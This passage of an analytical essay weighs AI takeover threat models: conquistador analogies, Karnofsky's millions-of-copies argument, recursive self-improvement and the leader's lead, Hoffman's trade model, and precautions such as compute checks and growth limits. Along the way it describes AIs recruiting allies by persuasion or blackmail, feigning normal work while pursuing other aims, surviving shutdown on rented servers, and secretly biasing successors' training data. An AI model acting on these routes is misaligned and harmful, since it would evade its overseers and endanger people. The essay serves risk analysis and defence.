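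Another objection is that local people did most of the conquering. At Tenochtitlan they made up about 99% of Cortés's army. *Myths of military revolution*, a peer-reviewed article, dismisses military innovation as an explanation for European expansion before the Industrial Revolution. It credits the Europeans' skill in finding local allies, and above all their deference to powerful states they could not have beaten. Kokotajlo also gives alliances a central place, so the objection changes his lesson more than it refutes it. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to destroy Tenochtitlan and may have thought they were using the Spaniards, who later broke their treaties. An AI could gain power in the same way, through people who believed it was working for them. By the same reasoning, it might have to defer to governments that were strong and united.

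Kokotajlo was also accused of picking only successes. He says he knew of Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that the same period would contain a third case, and then found Afonso. That is a reasonable check, but a search for conquerors will tend to find successes. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps six to twelve parties that had wandered the Americas, found little and starved. Afonso had failures too. Kokotajlo writes that Afonso had completed his plan by 1513, but his attack on Aden failed that year, and he did not secure Hormuz, at the mouth of the Persian Gulf, until 1515. A critic in the later discussion added that the Spaniards had much more trouble with the Maya, who had no single empire to capture, and that the Portuguese achieved nothing of note in Japan and even less in China.

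The cases support the claim that a small force can *sometimes* take over a much larger society without superior intelligence. They are less helpful for explaining how an AI would do it. The conquistadors had experience of conquest, which no AI has. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might make up for this, but that partly brings back the assumption of superior intelligence, which the example was meant to avoid. However, an AI could read everything historians have written about conquest and the politics of the country it was in.

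### Hundreds of millions of copies

An AI might not need to be outnumbered at all. Karnofsky (2022), in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, argues that AI of roughly human ability could be dangerous through numbers alone. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He uses estimates by Ajeya Cotra that a human-level system would take about 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ per second to run. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so the computing power that trained the system could then run

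10³⁰ / (10¹⁴ × 3.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 300 million

copies for a year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones. In an interview, Wiblin and Harris (2023), in *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*, he calls this a "population explosion".

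An AI that thinks faster than people can do the work of many of them. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes AI that could run as millions of copies on the chips that trained it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Three million copies at the top of that range would do as much thinking as 300 million people, though slow software and physical equipment might delay them. The copies could also share what they learned. If one found a security hole in a bank's software, it could write a note that let all the others use it, whereas a human thief would have to train each accomplice.

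Karnofsky sets aside why AI systems would turn against people and asks only whether they could win if they did. He argues that they could survive people switching off their servers by recruiting human allies, through persuasion, payment or blackmail, to rent other servers and property for them. They might also exploit flaws in a company's security so that they seemed to be doing their jobs while working on something else. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in revolutions go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

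A detailed reply, *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, argues that events would probably not go so smoothly. Karnofsky had supposed that human-level AI would arrive around 2036. At 2021 prices, training it would cost about $10 trillion, a tenth of the world's yearly output. Even if prices fell sharply, governments would probably pay for much of the work and direct it. The first country to succeed might have six months to two years before a rival caught up, so it might put the copies to work on drones, mines and surveillance before medicine or physics.

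The reply also questions whether anyone could use so many workers. A manager who suddenly received a million new staff would have to write job descriptions, build a hierarchy and stop people from duplicating each other's work. New products need prototypes, factories, trials and permits, and thinking faster shortens only some of these steps. But organisations could get years of practice with weaker AI, and more capable copies could manage the others.

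These are good reasons to expect less economic growth than the number of copies suggests, but weaker reasons to think the copies would be safe. According to the reply itself, a takeover is plausible, and the argument doesn't depend on there being hundreds of millions of copies. The reply adds that rival governments might build AI research sites with their own power supplies and missile defenses, which would be well suited to serve as headquarters for a rebellion.

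The argument depends much more on whether the copies would act together. Karnofsky grants that a balance of power among companies and countries is a reasonable answer to many horror stories about technology, but says that answer fails if AI systems side with each other against people. If the copies instead serve their different owners faithfully, the 300 million are divided much as armies and companies are now. Copies of one model share their training, so a hidden flaw in its aims would probably be present in all of them. People who discovered the flaw in one copy would know what to look for in the rest.

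### What recursion would add

Ord lists several ways in which recursive self-improvement could add to the danger:

- Abilities could grow faster than safety research, deliberation inside the company, and the public's understanding.
- Each new model could be such a large step up that society never got to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.
- The leader could pull much further ahead of a rival only a few months behind, so that the winner takes all.
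- A single AI with bad aims could deliberately corrupt all its successors.

The effect on rivals is easy to calculate. Suppose a rival always reaches each level of ability three months after the leader.

| Time ability takes to double | Leader's ability compared with the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times |
| 3 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 8 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times |

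If ability had been doubling every year, doubling that pace would raise the leader's advantage only from 1.2 to 1.4. METR estimates roughly that speedup for Anthropic. An explosion would move the leader rapidly down the table. The rival might shorten the delay by copying or stealing the leader's methods.

The table would be the same if the speed came from a vast purchase of chips. Most of Ord's list also follows from fast progress, whatever causes it. Corrupted successors do require an AI that helps build the next one, but they don't require acceleration. Suppose an AI writes the training data for its successor and secretly adds examples that favour its own aims. The successor may do the same for the next model. This could happen in a laboratory that released one slightly better model each year, so automated research can be dangerous even if it never leads to an explosion.

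Speed makes mistakes harder to correct. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the century after 1925 compressed into ten years. In this scenario, about three months separate the start of the Manhattan Project from the bombing of Hiroshima, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that if the negotiators had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have taken a far riskier course. People would not speed up along with technology, so living through the compressed decade would be like living through the original century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

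AI advisers might help people decide faster. But governments still need time to negotiate agreements, and some agreements, such as one to share power, may be possible only before anyone knows who will win.

### When self-improvement leads to dominance

A project that improves itself quickly will not necessarily dominate the others. Hoffman points out in *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* that self-improvement must also be the project's fastest route to progress. If an AI could improve more quickly by selling its services and buying what it needs, its progress would depend on the wider economy, and other projects could buy the same things.

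Ben Hoffman's model has two inputs, software that the AI improves by itself and hardware that it has to buy. Let *S* be the quality of the software and *H* the amount of hardware, and suppose that intelligence rises with S^α × H^β. An AI that wants to become more intelligent as fast as possible should then spend a share

α / (α + β)

of its effort on its own software and the rest on earning money for hardware. If software and hardware matter equally, it spends half its effort on each, whatever the price of hardware, as long as that price stays fixed. If α is three times β, it spends three-quarters of its effort on software. The more a laboratory needs chips for experiments, the larger β is and the more the project has to trade.

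One project could still dominate even if projects trade. Everyone can buy chips, but a project can keep its software secret, and the better its software, the more money it can earn to buy chips. Hoffman therefore thinks a single winner is unlikely if projects share their algorithms or license them for a fee, and more likely if the leader keeps them to itself. AI companies do keep secrets; Anthropic, for example, withheld much of METR's evidence. But employees change jobs, and rivals can learn a good deal from seeing that something works.

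Hoffman's objection concerns one project outgrowing the rest, which is only one way to gain decisive power. Cortés never outgrew Spain, and he relied on allies at every stage. Many competing projects could be dangerous too. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, and there is a higher risk of disaster once one of them succeeds.

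### Precautions

If the main danger is an intelligence explosion, precautions should apply to automated AI research. Ord mentions careful monitoring, meaningful human control, limits on how much ability can rise each month, mandatory pauses at set levels of ability, and bans on some methods. A limit of 10% a month would still let ability triple in a year, but it would prevent leaps that leave no time to learn from the previous model. Regulators would first have to agree on a scale for measuring ability.

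None of this would stop a model that was already capable enough to do harm. If the danger comes from many copies of such a model, governments and companies need to limit how many copies run, what they can reach (including money, weapons, laboratories and other computers), and how quickly organisations hand work over to them. In Karnofsky's scenario, the rebels need servers that nobody will switch off, so governments could start by requiring companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to check who their customers are and what they are running.

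The Incas' mistakes suggest other precautions. They had not heard about the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs, so companies should tell each other promptly when an AI deceives its users or escapes its controls. The Incas also kept obeying their emperor after the Spanish captured him. Karnofsky thinks AI systems might threaten political leaders or the heads of companies, and an organisation could prepare for this by requiring several people to approve any order that gives AI more power.

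Karnofsky's four proposals, as Wiblin and Harris summarise them, are alignment research, standards and monitoring for dangerous abilities, AI companies that take safety seriously, and better information security. He made them with a population explosion in mind, but they would also help against an intelligence explosion. A thief who stole a model could run thousands of copies of it or set it to work on its successor, and good security would prevent both. Better ways to detect hidden aims would protect people from a model's copies and from the models it helps to build.

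Other precautions reduce one danger and increase the other. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties, so that nobody gains too much power. This would make it harder for one project to dominate, but would also give rogue copies more places to run. A company that keeps its best model to itself reduces the number of people who can misuse it. But if the company uses that model to design a better one, its lead may grow while outsiders cannot see what is coming. Withholding a model from the public protects against an explosion only if the company also limits the model's use in its own research.
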